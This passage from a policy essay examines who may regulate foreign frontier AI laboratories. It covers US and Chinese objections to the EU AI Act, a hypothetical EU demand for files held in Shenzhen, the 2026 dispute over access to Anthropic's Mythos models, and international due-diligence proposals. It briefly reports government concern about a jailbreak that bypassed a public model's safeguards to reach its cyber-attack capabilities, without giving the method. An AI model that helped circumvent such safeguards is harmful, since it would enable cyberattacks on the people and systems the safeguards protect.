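The third objection is that European rules change what Americans can read and write at home. Republican majority staff of the House Judiciary Committee developed it in two reports, *The Foreign Censorship Threat* (2025) and *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026). Both criticize the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires large platforms to deal with illegal content and assess the risks their services create. A platform that breaks the law can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide revenue.

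The committee argues that large platforms have one set of content rules worldwide, and that applying different rules in each country would be expensive, would force platforms to track every user's location, and would fail whenever someone disguised it. It says European officials press platforms to change those rules, so Americans end up living under them too. The best evidence is a set of internal TikTok documents, obtained by subpoena, in which the company describes changes to its global guidelines in 2024 as "mainly related to compliance with the Digital Services Act". The new guidelines restricted, among other things, "marginalizing speech" and material "presented out of context".

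The Commission rejected the accusations as "nonsense" on the day of the second report, according to AFP's *EU rejects 'nonsense' censorship charge from Trump allies* (2026). Still, the documents are good evidence that a European law changed a worldwide product, which is the Brussels effect, though they are weaker evidence that the law required the change. In *Google v CNIL*, the French dispute over search results, Google showed that a large company can filter by country, and the EU's top court did not require more. TikTok may have rewritten its guidelines everywhere because that was cheaper than filtering by country.

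The committee also subpoenaed OpenAI in November 2025. The AI Act's duties for models mostly concern severe dangers such as biological weapons, and few Americans would regard testing for those as censorship. However, the Commission also treats harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. A laboratory that trained a model to be less persuasive about politics in order to satisfy the AI Office would probably give Americans the same model.

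### The FTC chairman's letter

Andrew Ferguson, then chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, tried to discourage companies from applying foreign rules to Americans. *FTC Chair Warns Tech Firms* (Ridgway, Simon and colleagues, 2025) reports that he wrote to more than a dozen technology companies on 21 August 2025. He relied on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices.

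In the FTC letter, Ferguson gives two reasons why a company might break that law by censoring Americans to please a foreign government. The first is deception, because American customers do not expect a foreign power's rules to limit what they can post, and the company may mislead them further if it does not prominently disclose the reason for its policy. The second is unfairness, because applying a foreign legal requirement to people outside that country might harm them even if the company disclosed it. Ferguson similarly argues that a company may deceive its users if it promises security and then weakens its encryption at a foreign government's request.

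Ferguson's letter is not binding, and it warns only of possible violations. A court would have to agree that following a foreign speech rule harms consumers, which would be a new use of Section 5. The letter also does not tell anyone to disobey EU law in Europe, so a laboratory could satisfy both governments by giving Europeans a filtered service and Americans an unfiltered one. The House committee, however, says that such separation is unworkable for social media. If the committee is right, a company cannot do what Ferguson wants without abandoning the European rule in Europe as well.

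Encryption is a better example of real intrusion than content rules. Ferguson mentions reports that the British government ordered Apple to let it read users' encrypted data. Criminals could also have used a weakness built for British police to read an American's files. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering its strongest encryption to new users in Britain but kept it elsewhere. Model security is a close parallel in AI. If a regulator asked for copies of a model's parameters and then lost them, the laboratory's home country would suffer along with everyone else.

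### One product and many regulators

Washington's last objection is that a company selling one product worldwide must answer to dozens of governments. Each government considers the benefits of its own rule but ignores the drawbacks for people elsewhere. If the EU delays a release by two months for an evaluation and Korea then wants a different one, users in Ohio may wait for both. The home state has an advantage because one regulator that can inspect the laboratory might learn more about a model than thirty that have to request information by letter.

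The EU can fairly answer that it has reduced this problem by replacing 27 possible national laws with one. American states have been adding to it with their own AI laws, which the administration also opposes. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court. Opposing both state and EU rules is consistent, but the case for a single regulator requires that one exist, and the federal government has so far objected to other people's rules much more than it has written its own.

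### Cyber sovereignty

China's position starts from cyber sovereignty, the doctrine that a state governs the internet on its territory as it governs the territory itself. The government made this claim in a 2010 white paper. In 2015, Xi Jinping told a conference in Wuzhen that every country has the right to choose its own model of internet regulation. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, lists the protection of "cyberspace sovereignty" among its purposes.

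The most important Chinese rules for AI are the interim measures on generative AI that seven agencies issued in July 2023. They apply to anyone who offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. Content must uphold "core socialist values", and a provider whose service could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm. Under Article 20, if a service from abroad breaks Chinese rules, the national internet regulator tells the responsible bodies to take "technical measures" against it, which in practice means blocking it.

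The interim measures and the AI Act both cover foreign companies because those companies serve people in the regulator's territory. China is stricter and keeps out services that the EU would admit and then supervise. In October 2023 Beijing published a Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls on countries to "strictly abide by" other countries' laws "when providing them with AI products and services". Given that position, China has little ground to object if the EU makes a Chinese developer obey the AI Act in Europe.

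The conflict begins when a European regulator wants information from inside China. Article 36 of the Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without the Chinese authorities' approval. A separate law on personal information contains the same rule. The ban applies whether or not the data is secret. It is meant to send foreign requests through the Chinese government, which can then refuse, delay or ask for something in return.

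The EU has a milder version of this rule. Under Article 48 of its General Data Protection Regulation, a foreign court or agency cannot obtain personal data from Europe by its own order alone unless an international agreement supports it, although there may be other legal grounds for the transfer. Both provisions protect a government's control over evidence on its territory, but the Chinese one covers all data and requires an official's consent in every case.

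China also has a blocking statute, a law that forbids people under a state's jurisdiction to comply with a foreign state's rules or orders. The Ministry of Commerce issued it in January 2021, largely in response to American sanctions. A Chinese company affected by a foreign measure of this kind must report it within 30 days. If the government finds the measure unjustified, it can prohibit compliance. A Chinese company that loses money because someone complied anyway can sue that person. Companies can apply for an exemption from the prohibition.

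These rules were a poor fit for the AI Act. They concerned foreign measures that stop Chinese companies from dealing with a third country, such as an American ban on trade with Iran. A European demand for documents about a model on sale in Europe involves no third country. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 is broader, but it targets "discriminatory" measures against Chinese people and companies. A request that the Commission also sends to OpenAI is hard to call discriminatory.

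### A request for files in Shenzhen

Suppose a developer in Shenzhen sells access to a frontier model in the EU through a representative in Dublin. The AI Office suspects that the company left out a dangerous result when it documented its safety tests. The Commission requests the training logs and full test records under Article 91 of the AI Act and gives the company four weeks to provide them. The records are on servers in Guizhou, China.

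Some of what the Commission wants may already be in Europe. The representative must keep a copy of the technical documentation, and Article 36 covers only data stored in China, so the Commission can read that copy without causing a conflict. (Sending it to Dublin may have needed a Chinese security review if it contained what Chinese law calls important data.) But the underlying logs are not part of the standard documentation and exist only in Guizhou.

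For these files, the company's duties conflict, because EU law requires a complete and correct answer by the deadline while Chinese law forbids the company to provide the files without approval. The company's lawyers could argue that the AI Office is not a "law enforcement" body because it has no police powers. But Chinese lawyers also use that term for ordinary administrative regulators, so a cautious company would assume the ban applies.

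The company will therefore probably start by asking the Chinese authorities for approval and the Commission for more time. This causes few problems if both agree. But Article 36 doesn't specify which authority decides or how long it can take, so the company may still be waiting when the four weeks are over. By applying, it will also have told its own government exactly what the Commission is looking for.

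If the company sends the files without approval, the Chinese authorities can fine it between 100,000 and one million yuan, or up to five million (about 600,000 euros) if the consequences are serious. They can also suspend its business or revoke its licence, and fine the responsible managers up to 500,000 yuan each. If the files contain state secrets, the managers could go to prison.

If a company ignores the Commission's request or answers it incompletely, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of 400 million euros would risk the full 15 million, since 3% would be only 12 million. That is about 25 times the maximum fine for breaking Chinese law, and the Commission might also restrict the model in the EU. The company will almost certainly still obey Chinese law, because its staff, servers and most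 of its customers are in China, where the government can close it, while the worst the EU can do is end its European business.

As a third option, the company could write a new summary for the Commission and leave the logs in China. Beijing might tolerate this, though the same ban could cover a summary drawn from data in China. The Commission might accept the summary if it answered the safety question, and might otherwise fine the company for an incomplete reply. The company could also leave the European market, but it would lose its customers there, and leaving would not cancel a fine for an earlier breach.

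A Chinese company has already tried to use its home law as a defence. In April 2024 Commission officials investigating foreign subsidies searched the Dutch and Polish offices of Nuctech, which makes security scanners. They asked for employees' emails, some of which were stored on servers in China. Nuctech argued that handing these over could break Chinese law, and asked the EU's General Court to suspend the demand. The court's president refused in August 2024, finding that the company had not made even a preliminary case. However, Nuctech had EU offices that officials could enter, while the developer in Shenzhen has only a representative in the EU.

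If the Chinese government formally ordered the company not to comply with the Commission's request, the company would be prohibited from complying, where before it had only needed permission. This might help it in Brussels, since it could prove that it had no lawful way to comply. But if regulators accepted that excuse, any home government could exempt its companies from foreign law by issuing such an order, and Beijing would have reason to do so routinely.

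### What a home state owes in return

A state that claims sole control over its laboratories takes on responsibility for what they do to people elsewhere. In the *Island of Palmas* arbitration of 1928, the arbitrator, Max Huber, held that a state's exclusive right to act on its territory comes with a duty to protect the rights of other states there. A later tribunal applied similar reasoning in the *Trail Smelter* case, which the United States brought because fumes from a smelter in British Columbia were damaging farms and forests in Washington State. The tribunal held Canada responsible and required controls on the smelter.

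The analogy is imperfect because smoke crosses a border by itself, while an AI model usually does harm because a person chose to use it badly. A government also only has to make reasonable efforts to prevent harm. Still, Washington and Beijing can't easily tell the EU to leave their laboratories alone unless they can say who is protecting the woman in Lyon.

American federal law does not do this reliably. Congress has passed no statute that makes developers test frontier models for dangerous abilities before release. President Trump revoked his predecessor's order requiring some reporting to the government, and the federal centre that evaluates models does so by agreement with the companies. The best federal tool is Section 5, the provision Ferguson used against European rules. Congress amended it in 2006 to cover unfair practices that harm people abroad if important conduct takes place in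 the United States, and the agency can seek compensation for foreign victims. In principle, it could act for a French user deceived by a Californian laboratory, but it chooses which cases to bring and the user cannot force it to act.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, and does not require the victims to be Californians. New York enacted a similar law in December 2025.

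For Europeans, this protection has large gaps. The company writes its own framework, and the maximum penalty is a million dollars per violation. SB 53 does not require California to share reports with foreign governments. A loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or injury, so the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 might not have qualified on that ground. The federal government is also trying to weaken state AI laws while it objects to foreign ones. A European victim can still sue in California, but American judges may send a foreign plaintiff's case to her home courts if they consider those more convenient.

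China has more binding rules for AI than the US federal government, but they protect foreigners even less. The 2023 measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, and Article 2 expressly exempts developers who do not offer their services to that public. A Shenzhen company that released a model only to foreigners would not need to submit a security assessment to the internet regulator under those measures. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, provides for more monitoring of AI risks, but in terms too general for a foreign user to rely on. Beijing's own initiative calls for Chinese companies to obey the laws of the countries they serve, which include the AI Act for customers in the EU.

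## The case that dependence comes first: a regulator needs access to what it regulates

Some writers think the right to make rules for AI is worth little to a government that neither builds frontier models nor controls who may use them. Defenders of the AI Act and their critics in Washington and Beijing argue instead about who holds that right. Sevenard and Cook (2026), in *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*, argue that Europe can write rules for AI but lacks the capabilities that make the technology powerful, and that this gap will decide its place in the world. They note that the European Commission conceded part of this point when it acknowledged, in an action plan of 7 July 2026, that companies outside the EU develop most frontier capabilities and that opaque processes often determine who gets them.

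A regulator has to test a model to check a laboratory's claims about it. A government that fears a model's ability to find software flaws would want to use the same model to find and fix those flaws first. If the laboratory and its home state can refuse both kinds of access, the power to fine the laboratory afterwards is a poor substitute. The 2026 dispute over Anthropic's Claude Mythos is the best test of this argument so far.

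### Who could test Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find security flaws in software better than most humans. The company feared large-scale cyberattacks, so it gave the model only to chosen partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, the partners were 12 American technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, plus 40 other organisations that Anthropic did not name.

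The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published its own assessment about a week later. AISI found a significant advance in cyber capability but could not say whether Mythos could break into well-defended systems. Politico spoke to officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe. Only Germany's agency confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model.

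The AI Act gave the Commission little help. Laura Caroli, who helped draft it, told Politico that the EU was on the sidelines because Anthropic had not released the model on the market. The Commission's guidelines do count some internal uses as placing a model on the market. Even so, the Commission had no power to enforce the rules until 2 August.

Britain had no law obliging Anthropic to grant access either, but it had an institute with more than 100 technical staff and 100 million pounds of public money, which had already tested at least 16 models and could pay above standard rates. The Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff, but rigid pay and slow hiring made it hard to recruit specialists. The British case is awkward for the AI Act's defenders, because an institute without legal powers obtained access that the Commission could not. It is equally awkward for those who think a state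 must build its own frontier model before a laboratory will take it seriously.

European pressure for access grew in May. Thirty members of the European Parliament wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, asking for access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The Next Web had reported in June that euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank also demanded access after learning that Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks rely on. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice. According to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission would ensure that it received access "if needed" once the AI Office's powers began.

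Anthropic told the Commission that it needed the US government's permission to share Mythos, Mint reported, citing CNBC. It is unclear what law required this. Export controls are a country's rules against giving foreigners listed goods, software or access without a licence. Lawyers describe the order that followed in June as the first known American export control on a particular frontier model. Anthropic may therefore have needed permission for political rather than legal reasons, as it was already in a dispute with the Pentagon.

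Anthropic and the Commission met in San Francisco on 29 May, and that weekend the company said ENISA could join Project Glasswing. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would be the first EU body with access. But the two sides still had to agree on secure arrangements, and in early June an ENISA official said the agency had no active access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*.

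### The order of 12 June

By then Anthropic had two newer models. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public, while Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, was available only to selected organisations. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company received an order covering both models at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model.

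The order applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, but exempted citizens and lawful permanent residents. Blocking users in Europe would not have been enough, because the order covered a German in Chicago but not an American in Berlin. Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

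The government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way to get around Fable's safeguards and use Mythos's cyber capabilities. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the warning came from Amazon. Anthropic replied that the technique had uncovered only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Lutnick's letter gave no details of the danger, so outsiders could not tell who was right.

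Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, by which the Commerce Department tells a single company in private that it now needs a licence. The department has used such letters fairly regularly for exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds for the order:

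- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

Both grounds are doubtful. The regulation concerns listed countries, but the order covered every foreigner, including the Commission's staff in Brussels and the subscriber in Lyon. It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet is an export, since the user receives answers but never the model's parameters or code. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, had said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A bill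 before Congress would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau did not already have it.

The government's best reply is that selling access to Fable might amount to exporting the technology if it lets a Chinese laboratory copy the model's abilities. The laboratory would do this through distillation, training its own model on Fable's answers to a huge number of questions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the regulations treat a similar case differently. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, but giving that version to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export.

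Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the statute's requirements for interagency review and public notice (Office of Representative Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told Congress in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global (2026)). Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside.

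Lutnick withdrew the order in stages. On 26 June he exempted certain "trusted partners", described by Anthropic as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, for Mythos 5. On 30 June he lifted the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day. In return, according to Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’*, the company agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on releasing future models and report malicious activity. The department reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed (The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*).

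The order lasted eighteen days, and for most of that time Americans were no better off than Europeans. This probably helped to end it, since American customers and members of Congress had their own reasons to object. Three days after the order, Regnier said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*. The exemption of 26 June was discriminatory because American organisations regained Mythos 5 and European ones did not. A future order that Anthropic could apply to foreigners alone would meet much less opposition in Washington and could last much longer.

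### What happened to ENISA

Reports differ on how the order affected ENISA. Heise's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* lists the agency among those that lost access, while Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos still accessible to early users despite US shutdown order* lists it among invited organisations that were refused access. Both relied on Bloomberg. Given what the ENISA official had said in early June, the agency most likely lost its invitation before it ever had working access.

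The order does not fully explain the refusal. It covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but not the older Mythos Preview, which the American companies Cisco and Dragos kept using. Anthropic could have given ENISA the Preview in June without violating the order, but it may have thought this unwise while negotiating with the Commerce Department.

Virkkunen raised the ban with the Trump administration, but access for foreign institutions remained uncertain even after 30 June. On 10 September, five months after Anthropic announced the first version of Mythos, Regnier confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 but said it would not get the newer Mythos 5.1. Britain's AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 either, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). Technical skill and good relations had put the British ahead in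 April, but they did not guarantee access to the next model.

The Commission has not said whether its new powers helped. They began on 2 August, so the timing is consistent with that, but also with a slow recovery from the June order. OpenAI was much faster, giving ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. However, Newman (2026), in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*, reports that the agency already had access to an earlier OpenAI model by then, so it had probably settled most of the practical questions.

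### When Brussels demands what Washington forbids

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it, and it can now fine a provider that refuses. The American order ended before these powers began, so the two never conflicted. But if the Commerce Department imposed the order again in November, and the AI Office then demanded access to Fable 5 for its evaluators in Brussels, Anthropic could not give them access without a licence, because they are foreign nationals.

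Anthropic would almost certainly obey Washington, for much the same reasons the developer in Shenzhen would obey Beijing. The Commission can fine the company, but its managers can go to prison for up to twenty years if they wilfully breach American export controls.

Anthropic could still lawfully meet part of the Commission's demand. It could apply for a licence, which Lutnick's letter expressly allowed for, and ask the Commission for more time. It could also offer older models and existing test results, provided the results contained no controlled technical information.

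The Commission could also use American testers. Article 92 lets it appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and the June order did not restrict access for American citizens working for an American firm. These experts could run the tests in California and send the Commission their conclusions. The Commerce Department might object that this was foreign access by proxy, especially if the report explained how to reproduce an attack, so a careful firm would ask the department first.

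Anthropic could also withdraw the model from Europe, but it would still be responsible for the period when the model was on sale, as in the Shenzhen case. For Mythos 5, Anthropic might argue that a model available only to selected partners was never on the EU market. The Commission could answer that Fable 5 was on the market and that both are the same underlying model.

The AI Act does not say whether an order from a foreign government excuses a provider's refusal. A provider can be fined only if it acted intentionally or negligently, and a company that refuses on its lawyers' advice acts intentionally in the ordinary sense of the word. Competition law is the nearest guide. In the 1997 *Ladbroke* case, the Court of Justice held that the competition rules do not apply when national law requires the conduct and leaves companies no choice, but that case concerned a member state's law. In *Wood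 Pulp*, American exporters relied on a US statute that exempted export cartels from American competition law. The Court found no conflict because the statute allowed such cartels without requiring them, so it did not have to decide what happens when foreign law requires conduct that EU law prohibits.

A 2021 judgment, *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland*, is more helpful. The German telephone company had ended its contracts with an Iranian bank, apparently to comply with American sanctions, even though an EU blocking statute prohibited compliance. The Court of Justice said that national judges had to weigh the economic losses the company risked if it broke the sanctions, and could also consider that it had never asked the Commission for an exemption.

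By analogy, Anthropic would still have a duty to give access, but it would have a good argument for a small fine or none if it had promptly applied for a licence and offered whatever it lawfully could. That argument would be poor if it had simply forwarded Lutnick's letter to Brussels.

Even a successful fine would not give the evaluators access to the model. If the Commission went further and restricted the model in the EU because it could not check its safety, it would be restricting a product that Washington had already made unavailable to Europeans. The best argument for putting dependence first is that the EU's most severe penalty against the company would have the same effect as the American order.

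### Build, bargain or prepare for interruptions

The June order divided European researchers. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin said that American models can be "shut off at any time, sometimes for opaque reasons", and that Europe must develop and run its own capable models (The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*). Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", with joint investment in foundation models, chip design and energy-efficient computing. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen wanted several European providers. Europe could otherwise rely on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer, but he warned that companies may stop releasing them.

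The Airbus comparison suggests that Europe could catch up, but slowly. France and Germany founded Airbus in 1970, and it first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003. European models would also solve only part of the problem. A hospital could switch to a Mistral model if Washington cut off an American one, but the Commission couldn't learn what Mythos can do to the hospital's network by testing Mistral's model.

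Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute does not think that Europe can develop models to compete with American ones like Mythos or Fable 5. He would secure access through contracts, tie them to investment in data centres and back them with credible trade threats. Such contracts could include access for regulators, which European models cannot provide. But a contract with Anthropic would not have bound the Commerce Department, and the company would have had to break it on 12 June. Data centres in Frankfurt would strengthen Europe's bargaining position, but an American company operating them would still have to follow American export rules. Röttger's proposal therefore depends mostly on the trade threats, or on an agreement with the US government itself.

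Thorsten Holz of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy defines digital sovereignty more modestly, as being able to use critical technology even during a geopolitical conflict, which does not require self-sufficiency. A bank could meet that standard by designing its systems to work with models from several suppliers and keeping an open-weight model ready on its own servers. This costs little compared with training a frontier model, and it would have been enough in June, when other Claude models remained available. It would work less well if the best model were far ahead of the substitutes, as Mythos seemed to be in cyber defence.

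### Chips and electricity

Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen agrees that a cut-off could seriously damage the European economy, but he doubts that Europe has the means to build its own alternative. He says that Mistral has "fallen far behind" in the past two years, and that new companies would lack large data centres and enough electricity. He adds that Germany generates no more power today than in 1985.

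The Commission's main answer is its Tech Sovereignty Package, built around a Cloud and AI Development Act and a revision of the EU's 2023 law on chip production. The Commission announced plans for the cloud and AI law in April 2025, aiming to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, partly through faster permits. It also wanted common rules for the cloud services that public authorities buy, which could steer public money to European suppliers.

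If the EU has 5% of the world's AI compute, tripling its capacity would raise its share to at most about 14%, and to less than that because others are building too. The EU also plans up to five AI "gigafactories", with about 100,000 advanced chips each. All five together would have roughly as many chips as the first phase of the French campus that Mistral hopes to use.

Electricity is a constraint, but a smaller one than Geiping's figure suggests. German generation has fallen partly because industry uses less power and imports are often cheaper. A one-gigawatt campus running all year would use nearly nine terawatt-hours, or a little under 2% of what Germany generates, so the country could supply a few of them. The harder problems are the price of power and the years a developer may wait for a grid connection. Europe can probably support a laboratory or two some way behind the frontier, which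 might satisfy Holz but would not give Rieck the independence he wants.

### Market power without a domestic industry

Defenders of the AI Act can object that the EU has often regulated products it does not make. None of the big smartphone makers is European, but EU law required new phones to have a USB-C charging port from the end of 2024, and Apple changed its iPhones worldwide a year early. Market power can also get inspectors into foreign factories. American law bars the sale of a medicine if its manufacturer refuses an inspection, so Indian drug makers admit American officials, with the Indian government's consent.

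OpenAI's behaviour supports the objection. It offered the Commission access to a cyber model in May 2026, before the EU could compel anyone, while Anthropic was holding back. Laboratories compete for European governments and companies as customers, and a regulator can benefit from that competition without having a laboratory of its own.

A phone is easier to regulate than a frontier model because an inspector can buy an iPhone in a shop, take it apart and keep it, whatever Apple or the US government later decides. Fable 5 runs on computers that Anthropic controls, and it became unavailable in one evening. Mythos was never on general sale, so the EU could not make safety tests a condition of selling it.

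Market power also works only on companies that want to sell and are free to, and Washington never forbade Apple to sell phones in Europe. If the home state blocks sales, the company's wish to keep its European customers no longer matters, and switching to a competitor helps only if the competitor is free to supply. In late June 2026, while the order against Anthropic was still in force, the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. OpenAI complied, but said that this kind of government control over access should not become the long-term default.

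## The case for shared oversight: agreements between home states and the rest

The White House could restrict Fable 5 with a letter and GPT-5.6 with a request because the companies that make them are in the United States. Supporters of shared oversight conclude from such cases that no state can supervise a foreign laboratory well without help from the laboratory's home state. They want an agreement under which each state inspects its own laboratories to a common standard and gives other states good reason to trust the results.

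### The no-harm rule

Such an agreement could build on an existing duty in international law, the no-harm rule, which requires a state to take reasonable care that activity on its territory does not seriously harm other states. The rule goes back to the *Trail Smelter* case, in which Canada was held responsible for a private company's fumes. In 1996 the International Court of Justice confirmed that states must ensure that activities within their "jurisdiction or control" respect the environment of other states. According to the Institut de Droit International (2023), a society of international lawyers, the court derives this duty from the due diligence a state must show on its own territory.

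Due diligence is a duty to make an effort, so a state can meet it even if harm follows. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), cites a 2001 text by the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts and clarifies international law. Under that text, a state must take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant cross-border harm, or at least minimise the risk. In a 2010 judgment about a pulp mill on the river between Uruguay and Argentina, the International Court of Justice added that a state must enforce its rules as well as write them, and must supervise private operators.

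By this standard, a careful home state would require its laboratories to test frontier models for dangerous abilities. It would also employ people who can check the tests, and act on bad results. It would probably have to warn other states too. According to a United Nations background note, after the Chernobyl accident governments emphasised a duty to notify any state that a hazardous activity might affect. If an American model broke into a hospital network in Lyon, the US government would have to tell the French government promptly, rather than rely on the company to publish the news.

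Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that existing law imposes a stronger duty. They consider the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not excuse a state from acting against serious or irreversible harm, a general principle of international law. In their view, this principle and the human right to life together oblige states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction, even though nobody knows how likely that is. They acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact scope, and the United States has long denied that it is binding law.

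Luo (2026) makes a more modest proposal for hostile AI-assisted operations that fall short of armed force. Home states would have a legal duty of due diligence, which they would meet by overseeing computing power. A state might, for example, make cloud companies check who is renting thousands of chips.

### What a victim state would have to prove

Suppose criminals in a third country use a Californian model to attack the hospital in Lyon, and France invokes the no-harm rule against the United States. France could not simply attribute the company's conduct to the American government, so it would have to show that the government itself was careless, and probably that a test the government failed to require would have prevented the attack. It would also need evidence that this model, not another, wrote the malicious code. The *Trail Smelter* tribunal required "clear and convincing" proof of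 serious injury, but its experts could measure the fumes from one smelter. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) finds the law on responsibility and compensation underdeveloped for AI harm that crosses borders.

A state has to guard only against dangers it knew or should have known about. Laboratories sometimes discover what a model can do only after training it, so a home state could argue that it did not know of the danger. The International Court of Justice weakened this defence in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. According to Völkerrechtsblog, a German blog on international law, the court said that a state fails in its duty if it disregards "plausible indications" of serious or irreversible harm. Anthropic's own warning that Mythos could enable large cyberattacks looks like such an indication.

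Governments disagree, however, about whether the duty covers harm from software as well as air and river pollution. France considers it binding in cyberspace, while Britain said in 2021 that state practice had not yet established such a rule. An article on Just Security says only that international law "arguably" requires states to take care over AI agents that companies develop on their territory. The International Law Commission began work on due diligence as a general topic in 2025, and UNIDIR notes that the first report on it, in April 2026, acknowledges a lack of clarity.

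Even a strong case might never reach a judge. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. The United States ended its general acceptance in 1986, the People's Republic of China has never given one, and the EU cannot be a party because it is not a state. The *Trail Smelter* dispute went to arbitration only because Canada agreed. The UN General Assembly could ask the court for an advisory opinion on AI, as it did on climate change, and neither the United States nor China could veto the request. The opinion could settle whether the duty applies, though it would not bind either state.

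### Certifying states instead of firms

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a new institution that would not depend on a court. Their International AI Organization would certify states, not firms or models, much as international bodies already audit states' supervision of aviation, shipping and banks' controls on money laundering. The scheme would work as follows:

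1. A group of states founds the organisation and agrees on minimum safety standards.
2. Each member writes the standards into its own law and sets up a regulator. One version would require licences for models trained with more than 10^24 operations (a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk), for the firms that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.
3. The organisation audits each state, checking both its statutes and its capacity to enforce them, and certifies those that pass.
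4. Members ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They can also refuse to export chips to those states.
5. After some time, the organisation may make these trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that a member which keeps trading freely with outsiders loses its own certificate.

The last step deals with a common weakness of treaties. Punishing a state that breaks an agreement also hurts the punisher, so each member waits for the others to do it. Here enforcement would be automatic, and members would have to act together to prevent it. Trager and colleagues admit that this version would be harder to launch, and that it could collapse if one or two of the largest markets left.

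Under this scheme, only American inspectors would enter the laboratory in San Francisco, and no French official would need to see its files. This meets Washington's objection about secrets and much of Beijing's objection about data leaving China. The subscriber in Lyon would depend on an American regulator, but outsiders would have audited that regulator, and Europe could close its market if the regulator failed.

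Aviation already works in a similar way. The US aviation authority checks whether other countries supervise their airlines to international standards, and it can bar the airlines of a country that does not. China accepts foreign crew licences for flights in its territory only if they meet the same international minimum.

A ban on goods made with uncertified AI would be harder to enforce than a ban on uncertified aircraft, because an aircraft has to land somewhere, while a model's contribution to the design of a car leaves no trace that a customs officer could find. Offices in most countries now use American models, so if the United States stayed outside the agreement, the ban would also cover a large part of world trade. A ban on selling access to uncertified models would be more realistic.

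The proposal also leaves out AI that a state builds for its military or intelligence services, so a government could avoid inspection of a project by putting it under its defence ministry. National laws have the same gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that exemptions for defence and national security, like the one in the AI Act, recur across the countries it surveyed.

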